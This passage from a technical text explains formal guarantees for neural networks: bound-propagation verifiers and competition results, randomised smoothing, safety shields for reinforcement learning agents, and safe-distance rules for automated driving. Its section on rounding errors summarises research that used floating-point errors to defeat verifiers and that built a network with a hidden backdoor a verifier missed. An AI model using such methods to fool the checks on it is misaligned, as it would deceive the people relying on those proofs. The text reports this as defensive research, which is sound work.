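where α can be any slope from 0 to 1. In the small network z runs from −2 to 2, so the upper line is z/2 + 1. Adding the lines for both ReLUs gives

y ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3

In a deeper network, the verifier starts at the output and substitutes these lines layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. This gives a single linear expression in the pixel values, whose minimum and maximum over a box are easy to compute. To check local robustness, the verifier computes a lower bound on the correct label's score minus each rival label's score. If all these lower bounds are positive, the network assigns the correct label to every image in the box.

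If the bound is too loose, the verifier uses branch-and-bound. Like Reluplex, it splits on one ReLU at a time, but it bounds each case to see whether another split is needed. In the small network, if the first ReLU is off, y is at most (x1 − x2)/2 + 1, which is at most 2, so this case needs no further split. The case where it is on needs one more. The verifier therefore proves "y is at most 2" with three cases instead of four, and the reduction can be enormous in a network with thousands of ReLUs.

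Each case comes with a condition that should make the bound tighter. For example, suppose the verifier needs the maximum of 2·x1 + x2 in the case where x1 + x2 is at most 0. The maximum over the whole square is 3. When x1 + x2 is at most 0, −β·(x1 + x2) is at least 0 for any multiplier β ≥ 0, so adding it to the expression still gives a valid upper bound. With β = 1, the sum is x1, which is at most 1. In *Beta-CROWN*, Wang, Zhang and Xu (2021) built such multipliers into bound propagation and optimised them automatically. Earlier verifiers handled these conditions with linear programming solvers. The new method was up to a thousand times faster, largely because it runs well on graphics processors. The α and β in the name α,β-CROWN refer to the slopes and the multipliers.

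### Depth, and training for verification

Errors in the bounds compound from layer to layer. For example, if a layer turns the pair (a, b) into (a + b, a − b), two such layers give (2a, 2b), so ten multiply the true range by 32. Interval arithmetic doubles the range at every layer, which multiplies it by 1,024 and makes the final bound 32 times too wide. Linear bounds are exact for layers like these, but they lose accuracy at ReLUs. For a ReLU whose input runs from −r to r, the upper line is r/2 too high at zero. This error widens the ranges in the next layer, which increases the error at that layer's ReLUs.

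A ReLU causes no slack if its input stays on one side of zero throughout the ball, because it is then linear. Developers who want a proof can add the verifier's own bounds to the training loss, which favours weights that keep the ranges narrow and leave fewer ReLUs undecided. The difficulty of verification depends partly on how the network is written. For one of the competition's benchmarks, the designers rewrite a network so that it has more undecided ReLUs, and the new version is harder to verify even though it computes exactly the same function.

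The price is accuracy. The standard network trained for ε = 8/255 labels only 57% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, while ordinary training exceeds 95%.

### The verification competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, or VNN-COMP, has compared tools every year since 2020. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe the 2025 contest in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. It had 16 regular benchmarks and nine extended ones, which fewer than half of the participants had voted to include. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the time limits for one benchmark total at most six hours. A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets none for a timeout and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The organisers scale the results so that the best tool on each benchmark gets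 100.

Usually nobody knows the right answer in advance. When tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce an input that causes it. The organisers found that the same input could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another, so they scored everything twice, first with no tolerance and then with a tolerance of one millionth. The scores and settled instances below are for the regular benchmarks and come from the scoring without tolerance.

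| Tool | Score (of 1,600) | Settled (of 2,699) | Wrong, no tolerance | Wrong, small tolerance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| α,β-CROWN | 1566.9 | 2,575 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1430.2 | 2,437 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1228.4 | 2,092 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,872 | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1,101 | 0 | 19 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 1,596 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 1,439 | 55 | 437 |

All 124 instances that α,β-CROWN left unresolved involved image classifiers. SobolBox searches for violations by sampling and optimisation, and reports a proof if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound", which is consistent with the last column.

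The designers of one benchmark hid a counterexample in each of its 50 instances. α,β-CROWN, whose own team had proposed the benchmark, found all 50. NeuralSAT wrongly reported proofs for 12 instances, and CORA for 18. Both tools use methods that are sound in theory, so the errors must come from the programs or their arithmetic.

Parameter counts are a poor guide to what verifiers can handle. The largest network, VGGNet16, has 138 million parameters and more than 150,000 inputs. α,β-CROWN settled all 18 instances for this network, though some allowed only a single pixel to change. It settled only 125 of 200 instances for two small vision transformers with under 80,000 parameters each. The transformer benchmark left out the easy cases, and transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs.

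The traffic-sign benchmark shows that networks with high test accuracy can have poor worst-case behaviour. Its two best networks label over 95% of German test images correctly. The benchmark has 45 instances, covering nine images across three networks, with pixel changes of at most 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 43 instances, and no tool proved any of them robust. With pixel changes of at most 1, at least seven of the nine images had a counterexample.

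The 2026 competition had thirteen tools and 24 regular benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won again, settling 3,164 of 3,373 instances and giving one wrong answer. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of object, it settled 160 of 200 instances, up from 129. Vibecheck came second with no wrong answers. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. That might be a real advance, but the benchmark's designers had removed nearly every image on which an attack succeeds, so a faulty tool that always answered "proved" could also get a perfect score.

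Some of the time limits in the competition are short, but longer limits still leave some checks unresolved. Of the 60,000 checks behind the certified accuracies above, 2,994 reached the limit of 1,000 seconds without proving anything. Run one after another, those 2,994 checks would take about 35 days.

### Sampled guarantees among the proofs

NNV normally computes over-approximations, but for large networks it can use conformal prediction, which its developers note offers "only probabilistic guarantees". For a single image and its ball, the idea works like this:

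1. Draw 999 images at random from the ball and run the network on each.
2. For each one, subtract the correct label's score from the highest rival score. A negative result means that the network got the image right.
3. Note the largest of the 999 results.
4. Draw one more image. Each of the 1,000 images is equally likely to have the largest result, so the new one exceeds the other 999 with probability at most 1 in 1,000.

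If the largest of the 999 results is negative, the method predicts that a new random image from the ball will keep its label with probability at least 99.9%. This probability is over the random choice of all 1,000 images, including the new one. The method works for a network of any size because it uses only the network's outputs.

In 2025, NNV claimed proofs for 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 instances, while α,β-CROWN proved 100. Kaulen and colleagues do not break NNV's answers down by method, but conformal prediction probably explains the difference. When the organisers scored the results without tolerance, they credited NNV with all 190 proofs, and it came first on that benchmark. They also credited α,β-CROWN with 29 counterexamples. Together these make 219 results for 200 instances, so at least 19 instances counted as both proved and violated. With the small tolerance, the organisers marked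 19 of NNV's claims as wrong.

Those 19 counterexamples are consistent with the conformal guarantee, because a ball can contain an adversarial example even if 99.9% of random images in it keep their label. A fairer table would list the two kinds of answer separately, because someone who reads only the scores could mistake a statement about random noise for protection against an attacker. In 2026, NNV claimed 93 proofs on the same benchmark, and the organisers found none of them wrong.

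### Proofs compared with attacks

Attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy. A typical attack, projected gradient descent, starts inside the ball and repeatedly moves the pixels in the direction that most favours a wrong label. It can miss adversarial examples, so accuracy under attack may overestimate robust accuracy, while certified accuracy may underestimate it.

The two limits are close for the standard network trained for ε = 8/255. α,β-CROWN certified 35.49% of the images and timed out on 1.34%. For the rest, either it found a counterexample or the network misclassified the unchanged image. The network's true robust accuracy is therefore between 35.49% and 36.83%, and a better verifier could certify at most 36.83% of the images.

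Networks trained to withstand attacks, but not to be provable, do much better against attacks. Since 2024, the best of them have kept more than 70% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, which is about twice the certified accuracy of the network above. Part of the difference might come from attacks that nobody has found yet, since many defences have looked strong until someone designed a better attack. Looseness in the proofs accounts for at most 1.34 points of it. Much of the difference seems to arise in training, where developers give up real performance to get a network that a verifier can bound. A developer who worries only about known attacks would choose the 70% network, but one who needs the answer to hold against every attack within the ball can rely only on the certified images.

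### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids bounding the network at all. The developer replaces the classifier f with a new one, g, which adds random noise to the image many times and returns the label that f gives most often. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ for every pixel value. If f returns the winning label with probability p, where p is above one half, then g gives the same label to every image within a distance of

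σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the radius is about 0.32.

The proof bounds how far p can fall when the image moves a distance r. The fall is largest when f returns the winning label on exactly one side of a flat boundary and the image moves directly towards the other side. The probability then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which reaches one half when r equals the radius above. The bound holds for any f and for every image within the radius, including those an attacker would choose.

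Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the developer estimates it by sampling, using the kind of calculation described in the first section. If 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, p is at least 0.99993 at 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. The developer generates the noise and knows its distribution exactly, so a shift in the images people submit cannot invalidate a certificate. An unlucky sample can still make a given certificate wrong, with a probability of at most 1 in 1,000.

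These certificates measure distance differently from the table above, as the square root of the summed squared changes. On this measure, the corners of the box for ε = 8/255 are 1.74 away from a CIFAR-10 image. With σ = 0.25, even 100,000 unanimous samples certify a radius of only 0.95, so the percentages for these certificates are not comparable with those in the table. More noise would extend the radius but make the images harder to classify. The method is also slow, because each certificate requires thousands of runs of the network.

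### Rounding errors

The proofs so far treat the network as an exact mathematical function, but computers round their results. In standard double-precision arithmetic, 10^16 + 1 comes out as 10^16, so (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 gives 0, while (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 gives 1. A network with very large weights could therefore behave differently in the verifier and in use.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used floating-point errors to attack verifiers. They searched efficiently for inputs to an existing network that disproved a complete verifier's robustness results. They also constructed networks that made an incomplete verifier give wrong results. Zombori and colleagues (2021) similarly designed a network with a hidden backdoor that a complete verifier failed to detect. Slightly perturbing the network's weights blocked this attack, but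 they suspected that other numerical attacks would still work.

A more general fix is to round lower bounds down and upper bounds up at every step, so that the computed range always contains the exact one. PyRAT's developers claim that their tool is sound under floating-point arithmetic when it runs on a CPU, but they do not claim this for the GPUs that make verification fast. Jia and Rinard argue that a verifier must also account for rounding in the network itself.

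In 2026 the competition's organisers began requiring the input of a reported violation to satisfy the property's conditions exactly. A tolerance on the inputs enlarges the input set, so one tool could prove the original property while another found a violation just outside the original set, and both would be right. If the output violates the property only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the tool that reported the violation still gets its points, but the organisers don't penalise a tool that claimed a proof. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* also sets a longer-term goal of requiring every tool to output a proof. If a small separate program checked the proof, users would not have to trust a large verifier, whether people or an AI system wrote it.

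For an ordinary network with a large margin between the scores of the top two labels, rounding is unlikely to change the answer. The risk is greater when the margin is tiny or the network comes from someone who might want to deceive the verifier.

### Is the ball the right set?

A classifier could have high certified accuracy and still fail in fog, or when the camera moves, the light changes or dirt covers a road sign. Most of these changes take an image far outside the epsilon-ball. Shifting a picture sideways by a single pixel can change the values along sharp edges by much more than 8/255, though a person would see the same object. An attacker who can put a sticker on a sign also doesn't have to keep each pixel within ε.

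Researchers who defend the ball usually treat robustness within it as a minimum requirement, because a network whose answer can be altered by an invisible change is relying on something other than what people see. They can also point out that the same tools accept other input sets. One of the 2025 benchmarks covers small camera movements in an indoor scene, and α,β-CROWN settled 99 of its 100 instances. Another uses a second neural network to generate slanted versions of handwritten digits, and three tools settled all 72 instances.

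Both alternatives also have limits. The example movements in the camera benchmark are 0.01 mm and 0.00025 degrees, far less than any real robot would move. In the handwriting benchmark, the guarantee covers only images that the second network can generate, so someone still has to check, probably by sampling, that these include the slanted digits people write.

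## Learning agents restricted to safe actions

The proofs for ACAS Xu and the image classifiers were about the networks themselves. Another approach is to restrict what a network can do, like the extra step that capped the small network's output at 1.99. A cap is enough for a single output, because only that output has to stay within the limit. An agent that acts repeatedly needs a constraint that accounts for later consequences, because an action that is harmless in itself can lead to a situation where the agent can no longer stay safe.

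### Supervisors that can only forbid

Engineers worked out the theory for factories and similar systems decades before anyone applied it to learning agents. *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1989) describes a factory as a source of events, such as a machine starting work or breaking down. A supervisor observes the events and can disable some of them. It can stop a machine from starting but can't stop a breakdown, and it never forces an event to happen.

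Let L be the set of event sequences that the factory can produce, and K a smaller set that the designer finds acceptable. (K also contains the beginning of every sequence in it.) A supervisor can allow exactly the sequences in K only if K has this property:

If s is in K, u is an event that the supervisor cannot disable, and s followed by u is in L, then s followed by u is in K.

Ramadge and Wonham call such a set controllable. A supervisor could often keep a factory within acceptable limits by disabling everything it can, but then the factory would do nothing useful. Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018) recount in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* that the goal is therefore to find the supervisor that leaves the most freedom, which they call maximally permissive.

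A single best supervisor exists because controllable sets can be merged. Suppose K1 and K2 are both acceptable and controllable. Any sequence in their union belongs to one of them, say K1, and an event that the supervisor cannot disable leaves it in K1. The union is therefore controllable too, and merging all the acceptable controllable sets gives the largest one. (Merging stops working once the designer tolerates a small risk.)

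Ramadge and Wonham illustrate this with a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms. The supervisor can shut every door except one of the cat's. The animals must never be in the same room, and both must always be able to return to where they started. In the maximally permissive solution, either animal may leave its room at first. If the cat leaves, the supervisor shuts the mouse in and lets the cat roam the rest of the maze. If the mouse leaves, the supervisor shuts the cat in and lets the mouse into the rooms it can get back from.

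Control engineers did not welcome the theory at first. Wonham and colleagues recall a journal reviewer who objected that finite automata, the simple state diagrams the theory uses, did not belong in control engineering.

### Computing a shield

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Because some of those actions are random, it may cause an accident before it learns to avoid one. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) put a supervisor, which they called a shield, between the agent and its surroundings.

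Consider a robot that moves along a row of cells numbered 1 to 5. Cell 5 is a drop, and the floor of cell 4 is so steep that the robot always slides from there into cell 5. The robot can stay where it is, go slow, which moves it one cell, or go fast, which moves it one or two cells. Nobody knows how often a fast move covers two cells. The designer computes the shield as follows:

1. Mark every bad state.
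2. Mark any other state in which every action may lead to a marked state.
3. Repeat step 2 until there is nothing left to mark.
4. In each unmarked state, allow exactly the actions that cannot lead to a marked state.

| Cell | Stay leads to | Slow leads to | Fast leads to | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3 | all three allowed |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 or 4 | stay and slow allowed |
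| 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 or 5 | only stay allowed |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | marked in step 2 |
| 5 | – | – | – | marked in step 1 |

The algorithm doesn't mark cell 3 because the robot can stay there. A cruder shield that blocked only moves straight into the drop would let the robot go slow at cell 3, and by cell 4 the robot could no longer avoid the drop. Bak and Tran's backward search from aircraft collisions used similar reasoning, but their networks had already fixed the action at every step, whereas this algorithm marks a state only if no action is safe.

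Alshiekh and colleagues describe the calculation as a game in which the agent picks actions and the environment picks among possible outcomes. The agent can win only from the unmarked states, and the guarantee covers only runs that begin in one of them. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) calls it hopeless to ensure safety from any other state.

### Why it is safe and maximally permissive

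Every unmarked state has at least one action that cannot lead to a marked state, since otherwise step 2 would have marked it. The shield therefore always has an action to allow. Any action it allows leads to another unmarked state, where the same argument applies, so an agent that starts in an unmarked state never reaches a marked one. Since all the bad states are marked, the agent never reaches a bad state.

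The shield blocks an action only if it could lead to a bad state whatever the agent does next. At least one possible outcome of a blocked action is a marked state. That state is either bad itself or was marked in step 2, in which case every action available there has a possible outcome that was marked in an earlier round. A sequence of such outcomes reaches a bad state after finitely many steps. A blocked action therefore cannot be part of any behaviour that is safe for every possible outcome, and the shield never blocks an agent whose behaviour is already safe in this sense.

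Neither argument depends on how likely an outcome is. The shield blocks going fast at cell 2 even if the robot covers the second cell only once in a million tries. Blocking the move is right if the drop would kill someone, but for a cheap robot with a soft landing, the shield blocks a million fast moves to prevent one fall.

The shield also does not make the robot move, and a robot that stays in cell 1 forever is safe. Some specifications also require progress. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a proof sketch for such specifications, in which the shield allows exactly the moves that keep the whole specification achievable.

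*Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023) gives a calculation time proportional to the number of states, while Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024), in *Safety Through Permissibility*, call it exponential in the dimensions of the problem. Both can be right, because each added component multiplies the number of states. Ten machines with five states each already have almost 10 million combinations.

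Shields are practical because the model needs only the details that matter for safety. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre hot-water tank that must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, up to 1 litre per second flows out, and the valve must hold each setting for at least three seconds. The game has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second. The shield prevents the valve from opening above 93 litres, since three seconds of inflow could add 6. It also keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, since closing it could let 3 drain away. The agent has to learn how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, which the model leaves out.

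### Agents trained with and without a shield

A shield can give the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from, much as a grammar can limit a language model's next word, or it can replace an unsafe action after the agent has chosen it. If the shield replaces actions, the designer has to decide what the agent should learn from each replacement. Alshiekh and colleagues tried two methods, one that penalised the blocked action and one that gave the blocked action the reward its replacement earned. With either method the trained agent may still choose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

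They compared shielded and unshielded agents on several simulated tasks:

- In two grid worlds, a robot had to visit regions in order without hitting walls or, in one of them, a moving opponent. Only unshielded agents ever received negative rewards, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster.
- A simulated car learned to drive around a block. The unshielded agent was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one learned faster and never crashed.
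- In the submarine game Seaquest, the shield prevented every violation of two rules about surfacing and left the score about the same.
- In the water tank, both kinds of agent found the best policy, but the shielded ones took much less time.

The shielded agents had no violations, as expected. For the grid worlds, for example, the designers built the shields from exact models of the simulators, so the proof had already ruled out violations. The experiments are more informative about learning. They suggest that restricting an agent need not reduce its reward and can keep it from exploring dead ends. However, crashes also reduced reward in the grid worlds and the driving task, so part of the shielded agents' advantage came from not crashing.

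The shield's design also affected which path an agent learned. In the larger grid world, only one agent found the best path. It submitted a ranked list of three actions, from which the shield took the first safe one, and it received no penalty for blocked choices. Shielded agents that submitted one action at a time or received penalties settled on worse paths.

### No perfect shield for a small risk

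Sometimes no behaviour is completely safe, or the only safe behaviour is useless. A designer might then accept a small probability of failure, such as 5% per run. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any limit on this probability strictly between 0 and 1, in some situations no shield can be both safe and maximally permissive.

Their counterexample is small. A fair coin sends the agent left or right. On each side it can take a safe action or a dangerous one that always ends in failure, and the overall probability of failure must not exceed 0.5. Consider four agents:

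| Agent | On the left | On the right | Probability of failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | safe | safe | 0 |
| B | dangerous | safe | 0.5 |
| C | safe | dangerous | 0.5 |
| D | dangerous | dangerous | 1 |

A maximally permissive shield must leave B and C unchanged because both respect the limit, so it must allow B's dangerous action on the left and C's on the right. But then D also runs unchanged and always fails. The shield cannot treat D differently because it receives only the history of the current run and the agent's current choice, which are the same as B's on the left and C's on the right. For other limits, Heck and colleagues adjust the odds by adding a random step at the start.

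A limit of zero avoids the problem because the total risk is zero only if the risk on each side is zero, so the shield can check each side separately. With a limit of 0.5, the two sides share the allowed risk, which can fall on the left, on the right or partly on both. Allowing only what B does is safe, and so is allowing only what C does, but allowing both is not. Merging therefore fails, and so does the argument for a single best supervisor.

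A checker with access to the agent's entire policy could distinguish B from D. If the policy is a large neural network, though, the checker would have to analyse what the network would do in situations that never arise in the current run. Shields are appealing in large part because they avoid that kind of analysis.

### Why δ-shields give no overall guarantee

Earlier shields for uncertain environments judged each action separately. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, define the risk of an action as the probability of eventually failing after it, provided the agent acts as safely as possible from then on. For a chosen number δ between 0 and 1, their δ-shield allows an action if

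δ × (risk of the action) ≤ (lowest risk of any available action).

With δ = 1, only the safest actions are allowed, and with δ = 0, all actions are. With δ = 0.5, an action may carry up to twice the lowest available risk.

Heck and colleagues give an example of how such risks accumulate. An agent passes through three stages. At each of the first two it can proceed safely or take a gamble that fails 10% of the time, and the last stage fails 10% of the time whatever the agent does. The lowest possible risk is 0.1. Taking one gamble raises the risk to 1 − 0.9², or 0.19, which a shield with δ = 0.5 allows. At the second stage the comparison is again 0.19 against 0.1, so the shield allows another gamble. The total risk is now 1 − 0.9³, or 0.271, which exceeds a limit of 0.2 even though either gamble alone would have stayed within it. With twenty optional gambles, the shield would allow them all,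 and an agent that took them all would fail 89% of the time.

The δ-shield guarantees that the safest action is always available. Jansen and colleagues wanted a relative measure because in some states every action is risky. In their tests on Pac-Man and simulated warehouse robots, shielded agents had fewer safety violations, performed better and needed orders of magnitude fewer practice runs. These are statistical results for the particular agents tested, and another agent could always choose the riskiest action the shield allows.

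### Shields that respect the limit

One remedy is to keep a running total of the extra risk the agent takes. At each step, the optimistic shield of Heck and colleagues multiplies the extra risk of the agent's choice by the probability of reaching that step, and adds the result to the total. In the three-stage example, a limit of 0.2 leaves a budget of 0.1 above the unavoidable risk. The first gamble uses 0.09. The second would add 0.9 × 0.09, or 0.081, which would exceed the budget, so the shield blocks it. This shield never interferes with an agent that respects the limit, but it fails on the coin toss because it counts only the side that comes up. The dangerous action adds exactly 0.5 to the total on either side, so the shield lets agent D through. A pessimistic shield also counts the worst case for the other side. It always keeps the risk within the limit, but in the experiments it was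 no more permissive than a shield that tolerates no risk.

Heck and colleagues therefore settle for a weaker kind of permissiveness. They call a safe shield saturated if allowing any further policy would make it unsafe. For the coin toss, one saturated shield allows the dangerous action only on the left and another allows it only on the right. Others split the budget, allowing it with probability up to p on the left and 1 − p on the right. Someone has to choose among them without a mathematical reason to prefer one.

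Their practical method makes this choice from records of what the agent tries to do:

1. Start with a shield that allows only the safest actions.
2. Take a recorded choice, along with the history that led to it, and add it to what the shield allows.
3. Compute the highest risk that any agent could now run. Keep the addition if this is within the limit, and discard it otherwise.
4. Repeat with the next record.

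The result depends on the order of the records, since an early addition can use up the budget for later ones. The shield can also learn while the agent is running, but it must wait until a run ends before adding anything. If it updated immediately, it would approve the dangerous action on whichever side that run took, which would let agent D through again.

The experiments covered four simulated tasks, three agents and three risk limits. The table shows results for the greedy agent, which ignores safety, at one risk limit per task. "Allowed" is the share of the agent's choices that the shield let through. The δ-shield here is a variant based on the difference in risk, because the original blocks every risky choice whenever a risk-free one exists.

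| Task | Limit | Risk without a shield | Zero-risk shield: allowed | δ-shield: risk, allowed | New shield built from records: risk, allowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corridor with a pit | 10% | 12.5% | 2.0% | 0%, 2.0% | 10.0%, 20.2% |
| Power management | 5% | 47.9% | 77.1% | 47.9%, 100% | 5.0%, 84.8% |
| Drone delivery, small | 20% | 24.0% | 20.7% | 24.0%, 100% | 20.0%, 65.6% |
| Drone delivery, large | 20% | 91.2% | 16.0% | 13.9%, 91.5% | 20.0%, 74.3% |

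Across all 36 combinations, the δ-shield exceeded the limit 12 times, often because it blocked nothing. In the last row, however, it was safer and more permissive than the new shield. The new shield also did not help an agent moving at random in the small drone task, where it allowed 72.2% of choices at every limit, the same as the zero-risk shield. Even the slowest version handled about 700 choices per second, so speed was not a problem. Heck and colleagues do not report rewards, so it is unclear how much the agents gained from the extra freedom.

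Shields that allow some risk need the probability of each possible outcome, while the zero-risk shield needs only a list of the outcomes. To let the robot go fast at cell 2 under a limit of one in a million, someone would have to establish how rarely it covers two cells. By the rule of three, that takes about 3 million trials without a two-cell move. The zero-risk shield also keeps working if the floor later gets wet and two-cell moves become common, but a shield built on the old probability could exceed its limit.

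### Continuous motion

Real robots move continuously rather than from cell to cell. In continuous control, the counterpart of the unmarked cells is an invariant set, which is a set of states that the controller can keep the system in despite any disturbance within stated limits.

Suppose a robot is at position x on a track that ends in a drop at x = 5. Its velocity is u + w, where u is the speed that the controller commands and w is a disturbance such as wheel slip, known only to lie between −0.2 and 0.2. Let h = 5 − x be the remaining distance, and require that

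u ≤ h − 0.2.

Even with the worst slip, the robot then approaches the drop no faster than h, so its distance from the drop after time t is at least the starting distance times e^(−t), which never reaches zero. At x = 4, the controller may command any speed up to 0.8. At x = 4.8 it must command a stop, and beyond that it must reverse.

A function like h is called a barrier function. It is positive where the system is safe, and the controller can always keep it from falling faster than a fixed multiple of its current value, whatever the disturbance. The constraint rules out some safe actions, since a robot that can reverse instantly could briefly exceed a speed of 0.8 at x = 4 without danger. A larger multiple would allow higher speeds.

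As with the shield, the proof requires only the range of w, which must be finite. Under a normal distribution, slips of any size are possible, so no bound would cover them all. The robot must also be able to reverse, because otherwise a constant slip of 0.2 would eventually carry it over the edge from anywhere on the track.

### When the model omits a possible move

The shield for the row of cells assumes that a robot told to stay will stay. Suppose it occasionally drifts forward at cell 3. The shield allows staying there, so a robot that waits long enough will drift into cell 4 and fall. The proof is correct, but it applies only to a robot that never drifts.

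If the designer had known about the drift, the algorithm would have marked cell 3 as well. The shield would then have blocked going fast at cell 1 and allowed only staying at cell 2. Testing could have revealed the drift, but if it happens once in 10,000 attempts to stay, testers would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it.

An unexpected move shows that the model is wrong, and an engineer can program the shield to report it, but it is less clear what the shield should do next. Alshiekh and colleagues count any departure from the model as a win for the agent, because the agent only has to be safe in environments that fit the model. Taken literally, their construction allows every action from then on. That would be a poor response if the robot had drifted from cell 2 to cell 3, where staying might still save it. A designer could instead restart the shield from the robot's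 current cell, which seems sensible, but no proof supports it once the model has failed.

Politowicz and colleagues try to avoid using a model. In their method, the designer lists unsafe actions directly, and the agent learns to avoid similar ones. This takes less work and may prevent many accidents, but the shield can block only what is on the list. For the robot, the list would have to include going fast at cell 2, which someone could add only after working out what happens two moves later. Alshiekh and colleagues argue that some model is unavoidable whenever the safe actions depend on the state of the surroundings.

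Adding every conceivable move to the model doesn't work either. If the robot might drift forward from any cell, the algorithm marks cell 3, then cell 2, then cell 1, and no shield exists. The designer has to decide which moves to rule out, and this is hardest when the surroundings include people, because physical laws don't narrow down their choices.

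## Automated driving: safe-distance rules and miles driven

On a public road, a designer has to allow for or rule out mostly other people's moves, so no car can rule out a collision by its own behaviour. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, give the example of a car surrounded by others on a busy highway, which has nowhere to go if one of them steers into it. A car can avoid such situations only by staying in the car park. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) also states that no car can ensure absolute safety on its own.

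Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, a driver-assistance company, aimed for a car that never causes a collision. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns five rules into mathematics: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another. The model sets limits on how hard other drivers may brake or accelerate, but assigns no probabilities to what they do within those limits.

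### Deriving the following distance

Suppose one car follows another in a single lane, with the follower travelling at speed v_r and the leader at v_f. The leader suddenly brakes at b_max, the hardest braking the model allows. For a response time ρ, the follower accelerates at a, the worst action it is allowed to take, and then brakes at b_min, the weakest braking allowed.

1. During the response time the follower covers v_r·ρ + a·ρ²/2 and reaches a speed of v_r + a·ρ.
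2. It then needs (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) to stop.
3. The leader needs v_f²/(2·b_max) to stop.

The minimum safe distance is the follower's total minus the leader's, or zero if that is negative:

d = v_r·ρ + a·ρ²/2 + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

Suppose one car follows another, both travelling at 30 m/s (67 mph). If the follower accelerates at 2 m/s² during a response time of 1 second, it covers 31 metres before it brakes. It then brakes at 4 m/s² and travels another 128 metres. The leader brakes at 8 m/s² and stops in 56.25 metres, so the follower needs a gap of 102.75 metres.

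The formula compares only the points where the two cars stop, which is enough if the leader brakes harder than the follower. Once the leader is the slower car, it stays slower and the gap shrinks until both have stopped, so the gap is smallest either at the start or at the end. If the follower brakes harder, the formula can fail. Suppose a follower at 30 m/s brakes at 8 m/s² with no delay, and a leader 31.25 metres ahead at 10 m/s brakes at 2 m/s². Their stopping points coincide, so the gap satisfies the formula, but the cars would collide after 2.5 seconds, while both were still moving.

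Derivations like this are easy to get slightly wrong. *Minimum safe distance* (Braun, 2018) corrected a small error in the original derivation. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to check that cars following the lengthwise rules do not collide.

### From one gap to a whole journey

A safe gap can become too short as the leader's speed and the gap change, so RSS adds a rule for when this happens. The follower may accelerate at up to a for the response time, and must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it stops while the gap is still too short, it must not set off.

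The proof is by induction. At the moment the gap becomes too short, it equals the minimum safe distance, which by definition is enough for the follower to stop behind the leader whatever the leader does within its limits. The cars therefore cannot collide before the gap is safe again or the follower has stopped, and the same argument applies each time the gap becomes too short. While the gap is safe, RSS does not restrict the driving software, so it is a permissive constraint, much like the barrier function for the robot on a track.

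When several cars are nearby, the follower calculates an acceleration limit for each one and obeys the lowest. This works because no rule requires a car to speed up. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that if lead cars also had to accelerate whenever another car approached fast from behind, a car between two others might have to accelerate and brake at once.

### No blame does not mean no collision

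A follower that obeys these rules will never hit the leader from behind, provided the leader doesn't reverse or brake harder than b_max. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also prove that if every road user obeys the full set of rules, no collisions will occur. *Vision Zero* (2019) adapts RSS to a preventive braking system for cars with human drivers, and its guarantee has the same condition. Neither result implies that a car that obeys the rules will avoid collisions in ordinary traffic.

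Suppose a pedestrian is waiting at a crossing where the pedestrian light is red. A car may drive past at normal speed, and if the pedestrian steps out too late for it to stop, the car is not responsible under RSS. The car must still swerve or brake if that would prevent the accident without causing another, but sometimes no such manoeuvre is possible.

In some collisions, nobody involved is to blame. The rules allow a car to rely on the vehicle ahead keeping its own safe distance, because drivers could not otherwise use motorways normally. If the vehicle ahead breaks a rule by swerving around a stationary car at the last moment, it avoids the collision, but the car behind may hit the stationary car without having broken any rule.

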